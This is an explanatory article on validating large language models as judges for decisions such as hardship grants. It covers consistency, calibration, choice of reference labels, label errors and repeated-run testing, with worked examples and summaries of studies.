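# Validating large language models as judges for high-stakes decisions: consistency, calibration and the limits of prompting

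## What an LLM judge is and what must be true of it

An LLM judge is a large language model used to score or decide cases. A case can be a chatbot's answer, a student essay, a claim for benefits or a request for medical treatment. AI developers use such judges mainly to compare systems, where a single wrong score does little harm. LLM judges can also make decisions about people, and an error may then deprive someone of money, treatment or a job. An office that wants to use one for such decisions has to know whether it gives the same answer to the same case, and whether its numbers mean what they appear to mean.

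In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the method and were the first to study it systematically. They used it as a cheap substitute for human raters of chatbot answers. Their best judge, GPT-4, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the human raters agreed with each other.

### From a case file to a verdict

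A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Randomness enters when the program picks a token, and the "temperature" setting controls how much. At zero, the program always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks less likely tokens more often.

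To judge a case, the office puts the file into a prompt with instructions, a rubric (the written criteria) and a scale. Its software can then either read the score from the finished text or average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) gives an example in which the model put 90% on a score of 3 and 10% on a score of 4, so the text showed a 3 while the weighted average was 3.1. Over five submissions of the same query, the text showed 3 every time, while the average ranged from 3.08 to 3.18.

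For a yes-or-no verdict, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the share of probability that falls on "yes":

P(yes) = q(yes) / (q(yes) + q(no))

Here q is the total probability of the tokens that spell each answer. The printed verdict keeps only one bit of this information, so a "yes" looks the same whether its probability was 51% or 99%.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested models from 2024 and earlier and found that the average score, weighted by token probabilities, was more accurate than the single likeliest score in 92 of 120 comparisons. But some vendors do not release token probabilities, so an office may have to ask the model to write a probability in its answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that this is a different measurement, because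 a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated written ones, or the reverse.

The meaning of the output also depends on the task. A judge can score one case at a time, or it can compare two cases and pick the better one. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, warn that converting one kind of result into the other is unreliable. An answer that scored 5 on its own can lose a direct comparison with an answer that scored 4, and a judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A judge can also check a case against a rule. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark for AI models, splits each rubric into criteria that each test one thing, and the judge marks each one as met or unmet. Comparison suits a contest for a few places but not an entitlement, because an applicant who is needier than the next one may still not qualify.

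### An invented grant office

In a hypothetical example, an office receives 10,000 applications for hardship grants a year. If an expert panel read them all, it would find that 70% qualify, so 7,000 applicants should get a grant and 3,000 should not. A language model reads each file and outputs the probability, from 0 to 100, that the application qualifies. The office awards a grant if that probability is 60 or above.

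The office has to validate the judge's whole setup, not only the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dear Algo*, used an LLM judge to evaluate a feature of Meta's social network Threads that adjusts a user's feed on request. They list the parts of such an instrument as the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, sampling settings and threshold. Changing any of them can change the results. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared LLM judges with experienced workers who had rated AI-written work on a nine-point scale. In one comparison, they kept the model and temperature fixed and changed only the prompting, so that the judge saw several responses together, with worked examples, instead of scoring one at a time. Its average score went from 1.21 points above the workers' to 0.65 points below.

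Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, kept the rubric fixed and changed the model. Upgrades within a model family moved essay scores by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. The threshold matters just as much, because if the grant office raised its cut-off from 60 to 75, some applicants would lose their grants even though no score had changed. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, therefore ask users to record the model version, access date, settings, prompt structure and method of computing the final score. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a test result still applies to the judge in use.

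### Five properties that can come apart

*Repeatability* is the extent to which the judge gives the same result when it is given the same case again. *Invariance* is the extent to which the result stays the same when only irrelevant details change, such as the layout of a letter. Together they make up *consistency*, which does not require the judge's results to be correct.

A judge is *calibrated* if about 70% of the applications it scores at 70% qualify, and likewise for every other score. (Some papers define calibration by the model's confidence in its own answer, so a score of 20% in the grant office corresponds to 80% confidence in a refusal.) *Discrimination* is how well the scores separate applicants who qualify from those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen qualifying applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen non-qualifying one, with ties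 counting half. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score drops by 30 points.

Five invented judges for the grant office show that a judge can do well on some of these properties and badly on others. The third example assumes that half of the applicants type their letters and that 70% of each half qualify.

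| Score the judge gives | Repeatable | Invariant | Calibrated | Discriminates | Errors at threshold 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to everyone | yes | yes | no | no | 7,000 wrong refusals |
| 70 to everyone | yes | yes | yes | no | 3,000 wrong grants |
| 90 for a typed letter, 50 for a handwritten one | yes | no | no | no | 3,500 wrong refusals, 1,500 wrong grants |
| 50 to all who qualify, 10 to all others | yes | yes | no | perfectly | 7,000 wrong refusals |
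| The correct probability given one document, drawn at random from the file on each run | no | on average | yes | partly | different on each run |

The judge that gives everyone a score of 70 would pass any calibration test, but it is useless because the office already knew that 70% qualify. The fourth judge's scores perfectly separate those who qualify from those who don't, but it rejects everyone because all its scores fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would fix this completely, whereas no threshold can fix the first two judges.

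*Validity* is whether the score measures what the decision is supposed to rest on. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant facts unchanged, and must change it when an edit changes those facts. They prove that how well a judge meets one condition puts no bound on how well it meets the other. They then tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At settings where the judges kept their verdict after about 95% of the harmless edits, they changed it after only about 32% of the edits that altered the correct answer.

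A judge can match its reference labels closely and still lack validity if the labels measure the wrong thing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, scored 1,600 text summaries with one judge and compared the scores with those of two groups of human raters. The correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers. Both groups' average ratings were reliable, so noise does not explain the gap. The groups were apparently rating different things, and the study cannot establish that either was right. In the grant office, a panel that unknowingly rewards well-written letters would produce stable labels, and a judge could predict them very well without measuring hardship.

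A judge can also be valid without being calibrated, like the fourth judge in the table. These properties are not fully independent, however, because a judge whose scores are pure noise measures nothing. Terminology also varies between papers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for example, counts agreement with labels as one component of "reliability", a word that elsewhere often means consistency alone.

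### Bias, variance and kappa

Take an applicant whose file supports a score of 70, in the sense that 70 of 100 applicants with such a file would qualify. One judge gives 50 on every run. Another gives 55 or 85 with equal chance. The first has a *bias* of −20, which is the distance between its average score and the correct one. It has no *variance*, the mean squared distance of the scores from their own average. The second has no bias and a variance of 15² = 225. The two add up to the expected squared error:

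expected squared error = bias² + variance

That makes 400 for the first judge and 225 for the second. At a threshold of 60, the first always refuses this applicant and the second refuses half the time.

Averaging many runs brings the second judge close to 70 but leaves the first at 50, so the two need different remedies. As Sunkavalli puts it, replication "sharpens a biased number". In that study, twelve judges scored student essays. Their correlations with human scores were similar, all between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and the most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points out of 1,000.

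Verdicts need a different measure from scores. The obvious one is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree, but raters agree on some cases by luck, and more often when one verdict is common. Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed proportion of agreement, and pₑ is the proportion expected if each rater gave verdicts at random at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through an example in which two obstetricians classified 20 fetal heart traces. One called 30% abnormal and the other 45%, and they agreed on 85%. Chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.69.

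In the grant office, a judge that grants everything agrees with the panel on 70% of cases. Chance agreement is also 1 × 0.70 + 0 × 0.30 = 0.70, so kappa is zero.

### One applicant and ten thousand

Much of the research on LLM judges concerns averages, such as which of two AI systems is better overall or what share of answers is acceptable. This evidence carries over poorly to decisions about individuals. Suppose a judge's scores are typically off by 15 points, and the errors are random in direction and independent of each other. Over 10,000 cases, the average is typically off by 15 divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.15 points, but each applicant's score is still typically off by 15. The judge that scores typed letters at 90 and handwritten ones at 50 has an average score of exactly 70, the true rate, yet it wrongly refuses 3,500 people. The number of grants can also be correct when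 many individual decisions are wrong. A judge that refuses 1,000 qualified applicants and accepts 1,000 unqualified ones awards exactly 7,000 grants, the correct number, so an auditor who checks only the total will miss all 2,000 errors.

Lyu and Thompson found a similar pattern in real data. Across 33 set-ups, the judges' estimates of the share of acceptable responses ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, while the workers put it at 61.1%. Recalibrating against the workers' ratings removed almost all of the average error. But the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings, and a constant that ignored the judge estimated the overall share about as well. Each response had only one worker's rating, so part of the unexplained variance must be the workers' own inconsistency. Even so, the result shows that an office cannot infer from a correct average that individual decisions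 are sound.

Anyone who has to approve such a judge needs to know what testing can show, and this depends on the property being tested. An office can measure repeatability by resubmitting its own files, and invariance by altering details in them that should not matter. Testing calibration and discrimination requires reference labels, and testing validity also requires a reason to trust those labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) similarly distinguishes questions that need correct labels from questions that need varied wordings of the instruction.

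The other question is which faults no prompt could fix. Suppose two applicants submit identical files but only one qualifies, and the fact that decides this is in neither file. However the office rewrites its prompt, the two scores will differ only by chance.

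## Choosing the outcome to predict and the labels to test against

Before the grant office tests its judge, someone has to write down what counts as a correct verdict. "The applicant qualifies" can mean several things. It may mean that the file meets the written criteria on the day of the application, or that the household would lose its home without the money. In an office that treats its old files as the standard, it may only mean that a caseworker would have said yes. Each meaning requires a different reference label, which is the answer the office checks a verdict against.

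The labels can conflict even in a simple case. Suppose an applicant has lost a job, owes two months' rent and forgot to enclose a pay slip. An expert panel applies the rules and finds that the applicant qualifies for a grant. The caseworker refused the application because the pay slip was missing. Six months later the applicant still has a home, because a sister lent the money. If the judge awards the grant, it is right according to the panel, wrong according to the past decision, and apparently wrong according to the outcome.

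### What each kind of label misses

| Reference label | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcome, such as eviction within six months | What happened to the applicant | What would have happened under the other decision |
| Panel's judgment | How experts apply the rules to the file | Facts missing from the file, and mistakes the experts share |
| Past official decision | What a caseworker did | Whether the caseworker was right |

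Outcomes come late and depend partly on luck, though they seem the most objective choice because they don't appear to involve anyone's opinion. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) studies LLM judges that score the reasoning behind investment decisions. The returns on those decisions may take years to arrive, and a badly reasoned trade can still make money.

An outcome is also often a stand-in for what the office cares about. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a proxy for their medical needs. Its cost predictions appeared well calibrated for both Black and White patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, because spending reflected need differently in the two groups, and a calibration test against cost could not have revealed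 this.

A panel can label every case within weeks, including those the office refused. Its labels are still measurements with their own errors, and Chang and colleagues argue that an evaluator should test a panel's agreement and stability just as one tests a judge's. The form of the question can also affect the labels. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes, including a dress code and a school meal policy. They took 2,000 images or texts for each code and collected 20 labels per item under each of two conditions. Some participants answered only factual questions, such as whether a meal was high in sugar, and the researchers then applied the rule themselves. Others read the rule and decided whether the item broke it.

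People found violations less often when they knew they were judging whether something was a violation than when they did not. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and online comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. In the meal setting, 37.8% of items received significantly different labels under the two conditions. The participants were crowdworkers, not experts, and the experiment does not show which way labels would shift when the question is who should receive a benefit. But it suggests that a panel that checks criteria one by one may produce different labels from a panel that decides on the whole application. The panel should therefore answer the question in the same form as the office will.

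Past decisions are the easiest labels to get, since an office may have thousands on file. But a high score against them shows only that the judge can predict what officials did. If caseworkers refused applicants for missing pay slips that the rules did not require, a judge that followed the rules would be marked wrong each time. Caseworkers also disagree, so the label depends partly on who decided the case. Some apparent outcomes are official decisions too. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists placement in foster care among the outcomes that child-welfare models predict, yet a placement happens only when officials order it.

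For an entitlement under written rules, the panel's judgment comes closest to the question the office has to answer. But experts who see only the file lack any information missing from it, however carefully they read. To find what is missing, the panel would have to phone the applicant or check other records for at least a sample of cases.

### Outcomes that past decisions hide

Because panels cost money, the office may prefer to test its LLM judge on outcomes it already has. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the difficulty with this in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if a human judge released that defendant. Earlier decisions determined which outcomes could be observed, so the outcomes on record are not a random sample.

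An invented example shows how much missing outcomes can matter. Suppose the office counts a grant as correct if it would keep the household in its home for a year. Caseworkers gave grants to 6,000 of last year's 10,000 applicants, so the office knows what a grant did for those 6,000. It runs the LLM judge on all the old files, and the judge's verdict is right for 5,400 of the 6,000, or 90%. Nobody knows what a grant would have done for the other 4,000, so the judge's accuracy over all applicants could be anywhere from 54%, if it was wrong about all 4,000, to 94%, if it was right about all of them.

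Filling the gap by assuming that a grant would have failed for every refused applicant would be a mistake. On those 4,000 cases, the test would then mark the judge correct whenever it agreed with the caseworker's refusal, so it would measure agreement with past decisions instead of how well the judge predicts outcomes.

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show what an evaluator can still learn about the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness. Without an assumption about how officials chose, the evaluator generally gets a range of possible answers. Liu et al. get a single answer by assuming that outcomes are "missing at random". In the grant office, this would mean that applicants whom caseworkers refused would have done as well with a grant, on average, as applicants with the same recorded details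 who received one. The evaluator can then reweight the known cases. If one in four applicants with the same details got a grant, each of those outcomes counts four times.

Reweighting fails if caseworkers refused everyone of some type, because there are no outcomes for that type to reweight. It also fails if they reacted to something the file does not record, such as an applicant's manner in an interview, and outcome data alone cannot rule this out. The problem also occurs outside the courts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests of lending algorithms on approved borrowers misrepresented the algorithms' accuracy and fairness for all loan applicants.

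Past decisions also change the outcomes that people do see. A household that received a grant and kept its home looks the same in the records as one that was never at risk. A model that learns from such records may give low risk scores to the applicants whom a grant would help most.

### Whether language models choose the right target

Analysts now ask language models to write prediction code, which leaves the choice of outcome partly to the model. Zhang and Coston tested whether models choose well by giving 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a task description, a data dictionary and ten example rows, and asking for code. The tasks came from child welfare, healthcare and job training. In the child-welfare task, hotline workers decide whether to investigate a report, so they need to know how likely a child is to be reported again *if nobody investigates*. The records include children whose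 families were investigated and children whose families were not, and an investigation can change what happens next.

Let X stand for the recorded details, Y for the recorded outcome and Y(0) for the outcome without intervention. The right target is the expected value of Y(0) given X. A model trained on all the records instead estimates the expected value of Y given X, which is the risk under the mix of decisions officials made in the past. One simple remedy is to train only on cases without an intervention. This assumes that officials had no unrecorded reasons for their choices and that there are cases without an intervention for every kind of applicant.

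Zhang and Coston wrote seven versions of each prompt, with varying amounts of guidance, and sent each version to each model 30 times per dataset. This gave 9,240 responses. The table shows how often the code used the right prediction target.

| Guidance in the prompt | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Six tested in August 2026 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Five newer, tested in September 2026 | 23% | 2% | 78% |
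| Plain description of how decisions affect outcomes | Six tested in August | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of how decisions affect outcomes | Five newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure all stated | Both groups | 99–100% | 100% | 99–100% |

The figure for job training may be high because the models were familiar with the dataset, which is well known in the causal inference literature. Many responses also described the problem without fixing it. With no guidance, the newer models did this in 57% of their child-welfare responses and 40% of their healthcare responses. An analyst who read only the explanation could easily assume that the code had fixed the problem.

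These percentages are not error rates for LLM judges, because the models were designing a predictor, not deciding cases. Zhang and Coston did not run the code, and the child-welfare and healthcare records were synthetic. An LLM judge did most of the scoring, although on the main measure it matched an author's labels for 104 of 105 responses from the newer models.

A better prompt can fix this fault, and with the newest models a few plain sentences were enough. But whoever writes the prompt must already know which outcome matters, and people may leave that choice to the model. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic randomly instructed AI agents to favour a particular outcome measure. Of the expert analysts working with those agents, 92% chose that measure. Correct code can also still rest on false assumptions. When the prompt told the newer models to train only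 on cases without an intervention, just 21% of the correct responses named any assumption behind that procedure.

### Cases with more than one defensible verdict

Some applications have more than one correct verdict, although we have assumed so far that each has only one, even if nobody knows it. Suppose the rules require a "sudden loss of income", and an applicant's seasonal contract ended a month early. A careful expert may conclude that granting and refusing the application are both reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* and trace it to missing context and vague definitions. In ordinary disagreement, by contrast, each expert is sure of one answer and the answers conflict.

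Most labelling forms make the expert pick one answer, which Guerdan and colleagues call forced choice. This hides cases where an expert finds more than one answer reasonable. They compare it with asking for a "response set", which contains every answer the expert finds reasonable. In an invented panel of ten, three members think only a grant is defensible, four think only a refusal is, and three would accept either. If the form forces a choice, the result depends on which answer those last three happen to tick.

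| Form of the label | If the three tick "refuse" | If the three tick "grant" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Refuse | Grant |
| Label distribution | 30% grant, 70% refuse | 60% grant, 40% refuse |
| Share who accept each verdict | Grant 60%, refuse 70% | Grant 60%, refuse 70% |

A majority label discards the most information, and here it flips even though no expert has changed their view of the case. A label distribution at least shows that the panel was divided, but it cannot distinguish experts who disagreed with each other from experts who each found more than one answer reasonable. It also isn't the probability that an applicant qualifies, since 60% of the experts voting for a grant doesn't mean that 60% of such applicants qualify. Only the response sets stay the same. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover response sets from forced choices unless the instructions specify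 how to choose when several answers seem reasonable.

The information lost by forcing experts to give a single verdict can lead an office to choose the wrong judge. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test cases are borderline, and every expert would accept either verdict on them but marks them "refuse" out of caution. Judge A grants all the borderline cases and makes no mistakes on the other 900. Judge B refuses all the borderline cases and gets 50 of the clear ones wrong. A scores 90% and B scores 95% against the forced labels, but A scores 100% and B still scores 95% against the sets of acceptable answers.

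Guerdan and colleagues found such reversals with real models. In a toxic comment task with eight models, forced-choice labels ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small second worst. When measured against response sets, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers 11 tasks and 9 models, reports losses of up to 31%.

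These models are now old, so the rankings are of historical interest only. The human side of the comparison is also partly simulated. The raters had given only forced choices, so the researchers constructed their response sets by assuming how often someone who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. They varied that rate over the range they had measured in the models. The size of the loss in a real office is uncertain, but a loss can occur whenever a judge and a panel settle borderline cases differently.

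The simplest remedy is to add a rule to the instructions, such as "if both verdicts are reasonable, grant". The people who run the scheme should choose the rule, since otherwise each expert will choose one without saying so. Where no such rule is possible, the office can collect response sets. If it already has forced-choice labels, it can collect both forced-choice labels and response sets for a small sample. In the experiments, about 100 such cases worked nearly as well as full information. The framework covers verdicts and other fixed options, but not scores from 0 to 100.

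However, labels that accept several answers can miss inconsistent decisions. A judge could grant one borderline application and refuse an identical one, and both decisions would be correct under the response sets, though the applicants would be unlikely to accept them. An office that uses such labels therefore has to test consistency separately.

### What wrong labels do to measured accuracy

A panel will sometimes reach the wrong verdict even when only one is correct. Suppose the grant office's labels are right 90% of the time. Then 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and nobody knows which. Three hypothetical judges would score as follows.

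| Judge | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 90% |
| Right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the panel's | 90% | 82% |
| Copies every label, including the wrong ones | 90% | 100% |

The perfect judge loses a point whenever the panel is wrong. The independent judge agrees with the label when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because there are only two verdicts. If *a* is the judge's true accuracy and *l* is the accuracy of the labels, then

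measured accuracy = a × l + (1 − a) × (1 − l)

which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An office that picked the judge with the highest measured accuracy would choose the copier and reject the perfect judge.

A judge can copy the panel's mistakes without seeing the test labels. The office may put some of the panel's earlier decisions into the prompt as worked examples, or keep rewriting the prompt until the judge's agreement with the panel rises. If the panel mistakenly rewards well-written letters, either step can make the judge do the same.

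When the errors are independent and the office knows how accurate its labels are, it can solve the formula for *a* to recover the true figure. If the errors are not independent, it can find only a range. Suppose a judge's measured accuracy is 90%, so it disagrees with 1,000 of the 10,000 labels. Its true accuracy is 100% if those are exactly the 1,000 wrong labels, but 80% if they are all correct, because the judge has then made 1,000 mistakes of its own as well as the panel's 1,000. Testing more cases does not narrow this range. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same point about training, where a larger sample does not reduce the bias caused by wrong labels.

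An office can partly check for wrong labels by having someone else label the cases independently. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) did this for one model and found that label disagreement explained 11% of its apparent mistakes. On the other 89%, both labellers agreed and the model was wrong. However, a second labeller cannot expose mistakes that both labellers make. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) points out that developers normally see accuracy against the original labels but want accuracy against corrected ones.

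No prompt can remove this limit, because a prompt doesn't change the labels. If rewriting the prompt raises measured accuracy from 90% to 95%, the judge may have become more accurate, or it may now repeat more of the panel's mistakes. It may even have become less accurate, since a perfect judge would score 90% against these labels and one that scores 95% must be making some errors. To find out which has happened, the office needs better labels from experts who have more time or more facts. If the target is what a grant would have done for a household that never received one, even those experts can only estimate the answer.

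## Giving the judge the same case twice

An office can test repeatability without labels by submitting the same file to the same judge several times and counting how often the result changes. If an applicant scores 64 on one run and 57 on the next, the first run leads to a grant and the second to a refusal, even though the file, prompt and threshold are the same.

### Why identical files get different results

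The most familiar reason a judge gives different answers to the same case is sampling, the random choice of tokens at any temperature above zero. If "refuse" has a probability of 20%, about one run in five ends in a refusal. Runs can diverge more when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because every token depends on the ones before it. One run may open with the applicant's rent arrears and another with a missing pay slip, and the rest of each text builds on that opening.

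Results still vary at a temperature of zero, although that setting should prevent it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the variation to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in random orders and got 102 different totals.

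A judge can give different answers to the same case because the server processes requests in groups, called batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of addition and so the rounding. The grant office's file may therefore get slightly different token probabilities when the server is busy. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the program picks, and then the rest of the output. Engineers often blamed the processor's cores for finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines rejects this explanation because a graphics chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time.

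The fix is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This requires rewriting three of the operations inside the model and makes it somewhat slower. When only a few requests arrive together, the fastest method is to divide each sum among several cores. A server with a fixed order must either give up that method or also use it for large batches, where it is wasteful. This source of variation comes from the engineering and is not inherent to language models. An office that runs a model on its own machines can remove it if it also keeps its hardware and software versions fixed, but an office that rents a model depends on the vendor to do so.

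The vendor can also change the model without telling anyone, leaving the office with a different judge under the same name. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) shows how much an announced version change can matter. Language models rated papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, on a scale from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 count as acceptance. Rerunning Claude Opus 4.6 changed one paper's verdict, and so did rerunning Opus 5.5. Replacing Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5, released seven months later, moved 15 of 22 papers from acceptance to rejection and none the other way. A silent update may be a much smaller change, but an office that sees many verdicts change in the same direction should still suspect a new model before chance.

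### What a deterministic setting hides

Suppose the office removes all of this randomness, so that the same file always gets the same verdict. Two applicants receive grants on every run, but the model gave "grant" a probability of 99% for one and 51% for the other. With sampling on, the second applicant would have been refused about half the time, and the office would have noticed. Without it, the two grants look equally secure, though a retyped date might be enough to turn 51% into 49% and the second grant into a refusal.

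The office could get the same perfect repeatability by saving the first verdict on each file and returning the saved copy whenever someone asked again, but this would not be evidence that the verdict was sound.

Reading the token probabilities helps if the judge answers at once, but it helps less if the judge reasons first, because the probabilities of the verdict then depend on the reasoning already written. After listing four grounds for refusal, the model may put 99% on "refuse", even if half of the other texts it could have written would have ended in a grant. Only repeated runs with sampling switched on would show this.

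A fixed setting also doesn't seem to make judges more accurate. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight models decide whether summaries were factually consistent with their source articles. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Judge | Average single run | Sampling off | Majority of three runs |
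|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching sampling off hurts performance. But the losses are no larger than the usual spread between single runs, so a safer conclusion is that it brought no gain. A majority vote over three runs did better with all three models.

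A deterministic setting is still useful to an office that must answer appeals, because staff can reproduce the decision they are defending. The office can run its live system without sampling and test a copy with sampling on to find the cases where the model was close to the other verdict.

### How to run the test

The office should run the test on its own files, because repeatability depends on how many cases are close to the threshold. It needs a random sample to learn how much of its caseload is unstable. It also needs extra files from around the threshold, such as those that first scored between 50 and 70, because a random sample may contain too few of them. It should report the two groups separately, since a pooled figure would not accurately describe either group.

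Every run must use the settings of the live system and start in a new session, with no access to the earlier answer. The office should also check that its software does not return a stored result. Runs made within the same minute may share the same server load and model version, so it is better to spread them over several days and times of day.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defines the *flip rate* of a case as the share of runs that depart from its most common verdict:

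flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict / all runs)

If ten runs produce eight grants and two refusals, the flip rate is 20%. The other basic measure is the *exact-match rate*, the share of cases that get the same result in every run. The office should compute it separately for scores and verdicts.

Both measures depend on the number of runs. Suppose a file gets its usual verdict 90% of the time. Two runs will agree 82% of the time, but ten runs will all agree only 35% of the time. An exact-match rate from a study with two runs therefore can't be compared directly with one from a study with ten. The flip rate comes out too low when there are few runs. With three runs and two possible verdicts, it cannot exceed 33%, even if every verdict is a coin toss.

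The number of runs needed depends on whether the office wants to measure the judge's consistency overall or on a single application. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to ten runs and settled on three, because more runs made no significant difference to a judge's overall agreement with itself. For an overall figure, adding cases helps more than adding runs. But three runs provide very little information about any one applicant. A file with a true flip rate of 26% still has a 5% chance of showing no flips in ten runs. After 50 runs without a flip, the office can rule out a rate above about 6% with 95% confidence. The grant office might run 200 random files ten times each and 50 files near the threshold 50 times each, for a total of 4,500 runs.

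### How well judges repeat themselves

Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare pairs of answers to 29 tasks, ranging from coding to ethics, with 50 runs per case at a temperature of 1. The average flip rate was 13.6%, but few tasks were close to it. GPT-4o-mini had a median flip rate of 4%. It never changed its verdict on eight tasks, and its flip rate was above 20% on another eight. GPT-4.1-mini reached 56% on a reasoning task. A rate above 50% was possible only because the judges could also declare a tie.

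These figures are probably too high for an ordinary caseload. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and calls the study a stress test. The order of the two answers also varied from run to run, so some flips may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. Both models are also small and now old. The result is best taken as a sign of what can happen near a threshold, where the evidence is almost balanced.

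Two smaller experiments in the same study help to separate the causes. In the first, which ran each task ten times at a temperature of zero, verdicts still flipped, but less often. In the second, Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning and ran each version 20 times on ten of the tasks. The majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. When a case is nearly tied, the majority can differ by chance between two sets of 20 runs, so the wording may not explain all of these changes. But repeating a single prompt measures only one of several sources of variation, so an office that does this will never see the effect of wording, however many runs it makes.

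Haldar and Hockenmaier measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but works for any number of runs. A value of 0.8 is the usual standard for good agreement. On the factual consistency of summaries, Llama 3.1 reached 0.33, DeepSeek-R1 0.63 and Qwen 3 0.79. When the same models had to choose the better of two chatbot conversations, or call a tie, the values fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for just 61.3% of the pairs. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were consistent when they rated a summary's coherence but very inconsistent when they rated its fluency, so an office whose rubric has several parts should test repeatability on each one.

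Newer models are more consistent, though not perfectly so. In October 2026, a University of Auckland team led by Zongrui Yang published a study of repeated AI reviews of ICLR papers. According to *56.5% Score Drift*, a news report on the study (Voss, 2026), the team had several models review 200 papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. The steadiest model, GPT-6 Sol, gave identical scores in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%.

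Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard, although Voss treats these numbers as a basic failure. If a model gave each paper its usual score 94% of the time, it would give the same score in all ten runs for only about 54% of papers. The scores also stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of the papers. Whether a one-point change matters depends on the cut-off. A paper that moves between 3 and 4 may be rejected either way, while one that moves between 6 and 7 may be accepted in one run and rejected in the next.

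In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had models rate each of 150 papers twice on a six-level scale. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated the papers directly, its second rating differed from its first in 6% of cases. For Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, the figure was 5%. The other models and settings ranged from 10% to 38%. Current judges therefore differ greatly in repeatability, and an office cannot assume that a recent model will rate consistently.

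### Why fine scales repeat worse than verdicts

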